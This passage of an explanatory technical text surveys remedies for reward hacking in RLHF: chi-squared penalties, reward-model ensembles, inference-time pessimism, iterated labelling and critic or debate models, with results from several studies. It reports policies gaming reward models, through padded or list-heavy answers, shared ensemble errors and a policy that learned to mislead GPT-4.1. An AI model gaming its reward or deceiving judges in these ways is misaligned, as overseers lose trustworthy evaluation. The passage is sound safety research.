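Suppose *r* is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the true reward might fall. Training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ² favours policies with a higher guaranteed minimum.

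The chi-squared divergence responds much more strongly than KL divergence when rare behaviour becomes common. In the heavy-tail example, it is about a million.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in Pan and colleagues' simulators. The figures are medians over five seeds, using the best strength for each penalty. The last column compares each policy's improvement over the base policy with that of a policy trained on the true reward.

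| Environment | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Share of possible improvement with χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | 84% |
| COVID | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | 11% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | 86% |

The penalty on situations prevented reward hacking in all three environments, but in the COVID simulator it also prevented most of the possible improvement. The best policy there may behave so unlike the base policy that any limit that prevents reward hacking also rules it out. The researchers also chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer usually can't observe. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires an estimate of *r*.

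For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, restricting actions and restricting situations are the same, because the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives. The distinction matters more for agents that use tools over many steps, because each action affects what the agent sees next. In an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, and training on the proxy alone reduced this to 9.16. Adding a KL penalty gave 16.81 and a χ² penalty gave 16.94, so the choice of divergence mattered much less than having a penalty.

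The theorem holds for policies of any size, but applying it to a complex environment requires approximation. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. A more capable policy might find errors in that network too, although they keep retraining it as the policy learns, which should make this harder. They didn't vary the policy's size, so their results don't show whether larger policies find such errors.

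### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust answers whose scores differ between them. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores in three ways. The table illustrates these methods with invented scores.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
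| Honest | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Exploits one model | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 6.0 | 1.36 | 0.1 | −1.33 |
| Exploits all five | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Taking the mean fails to reject the first exploit because one very high score raises the mean. The two cautious methods reject it, but no way of combining the scores can reject an exploit that all five models score highly.

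Coste and colleagues used a gold model to supply the labels and reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement between people. Best-of-n with n up to 12,500 did not overoptimise under either cautious method, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods only reduced overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong.

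Ensembles did less well with human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using different random seeds. From each one, they trained five reward models per task. All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on familiar answers. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

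Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles whose members came from different runs raised it to 90%.

Even the varied ensembles shared some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. A model trained to summarize using human preferences wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more of the source text. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved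 so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. In that case, disagreement between the reward models is a poor warning of error.

Ensembles of reward models still help when their members are larger. Coste and colleagues found gains even with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were about the size of their policy. When Eisenstein and colleagues used varied ensembles, the evaluator model's score fell during reinforcement learning only with the smallest members. But the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, and a different judge detected more reward hacking, even with the largest members. Using larger members therefore doesn't remove the errors they all learn. Neither study tested whether a larger policy finds those errors sooner.

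### Pessimism with many samples

Best-of-n gets riskier as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the maximum score of 1, and the reward model scores all other answers correctly and below 1. The chance of choosing a worthless answer is then about 1% with 100 samples and about 63% with 10,000.

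*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average. If ε is the root mean square error of the model's scores over the starting policy's answers, the loss from these errors can grow roughly as √n × ε. In the example, ε is 0.01, so the loss can reach the full range of the reward at n = 10,000.

Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, sets a threshold and ignores answers that score below it. Above the threshold, it multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount proportional to

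(score − threshold) / β

It then samples an answer using the adjusted probabilities. Because the adjustment grows only in proportion to the score, no answer can become much more than 1/β times as likely as before. With β = 0.1, the worthless answers in the example would appear at most about once in 1,000 attempts, however many samples the system draws. The cap resembles a quantilizer's, but this method still gives more weight to higher-scoring answers within the selected group.

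Huang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β and enough samples, the expected loss has an upper limit that doesn't rise as n grows. Performance can still decline from a lucky start, but not below the guaranteed level. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n, but rose and then stayed essentially level under the pessimistic method. The best β depends on the reward model's error and on how often the starting policy gives good answers, so developers have to tune it.

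A larger policy could make this guarantee better or worse. Huang and colleagues show that no method using the same information can guarantee a loss below about ¼ × √C × ε, where C measures how rarely the starting policy produces the best answers. If good answers make up 1% of its output, C is 100, and with ε at 0.01 the minimum is 0.025. If a larger policy gives good answers one time in 16, C falls to 16 and the minimum to 0.01. But if the larger policy's answers are also harder to judge and ε rises to 0.03, the minimum is 0.03, slightly worse than the smaller policy's 0.025.

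Another way to be pessimistic is to penalise unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this by adapting a method that measures novelty by how badly a trained network predicts the output of a fixed random one. It proves an improvement over best-of-n in a deliberately simplified setting, so the proof doesn't establish that the method would work against a large policy.

### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

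The remedies above all reuse the same human comparisons. A developer can instead collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model, and optimise again. If the policy has begun to write padded answers, the judges will see them and can mark them down.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this helps. If *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance *d*, the gain in gold score is

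R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Over the same distance *d*, *k* rounds of labelling gain *b·d·log k* more than a single round. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, one round gains 1.36 and four rounds gain 3.24.

The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If both assumptions held indefinitely, each round could take the policy to a new peak and add another 1.36. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. They also point out that repeating the process doesn't reduce the losses reflected in *a*, such as those from random error.

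In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but the improvements levelled off after the third. At divergences above about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies' scores stayed positive. Some overoptimisation remained in every variant they tested.

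Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because this gave it four times as much data by the last round. Training on only the latest comparisons, with the amount of data held constant, also did much better than the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even without more data.

The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable option. A policy carried over from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Fresh labels can correct the reward model while the policy keeps the behaviour it learned from an earlier one.

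These results don't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula. The distances can't be added together because the policy restarts, and training on more comparisons should change *b*. The diminishing improvements are consistent with the logarithm in the formula, but many other curves would fit them too.

Increasing the reward model from 70 million to 160 million parameters improved the results, especially for ensembles made from the reward models of successive rounds. Wolf and colleagues kept the policy's size fixed, partly because Gao and colleagues had found that it didn't affect the shape of the curve. Wolf and colleagues therefore didn't test whether a larger policy would need more frequent labelling.

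Choosing which answers people should label may be hard. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that labeling the answers on which an ensemble disagrees most was no better than choosing at random, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest a further problem, since the ensemble's models agree on the errors they share and this method would never send those errors to a person.

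### Help for human judges

Fresh labels work only if the judge can recognise what is wrong with an answer. The gold model in Wolf and colleagues' experiment applied the same standard to every answer, however strange. But a human judge may overlook a convincing mistake, and the new comparisons would then reward it again.

One proposal is to give the judge a *critic model*, which reads the answer and points out possible errors. In the example from Section 8, reviewers miss a serious mistake in 7% of the larger model's programs. If a critic catches half of the mistakes that reviewers miss, and the reviewers believe it, the figure falls to 3.5%, which is still higher than the smaller model's 2%. False alarms would reduce the benefit by using up the reviewers' time or making them ignore the critic.

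In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. The method assumes that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. This is plausible when the judge can check the disputed point. If a model invents a quotation from a story, for example, its opponent can point the judge to the passage where the quotation should be. But if the dispute depends on a proof that the judge can't follow, the more persuasive model may win even if it is wrong.

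Unlike a person working alone, a critic or debater can improve as the policy does. But a critic built from the same pretrained model as the policy may also miss the policy's errors, just as members of an ensemble can share errors. A more capable judge is not enough by itself either, since an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to mislead GPT-4.1 in the experiment in Section 6. A test of these methods should therefore train a policy against the assisted judge and then check its answers independently, because training rewards the policy for mistakes the critic misses.
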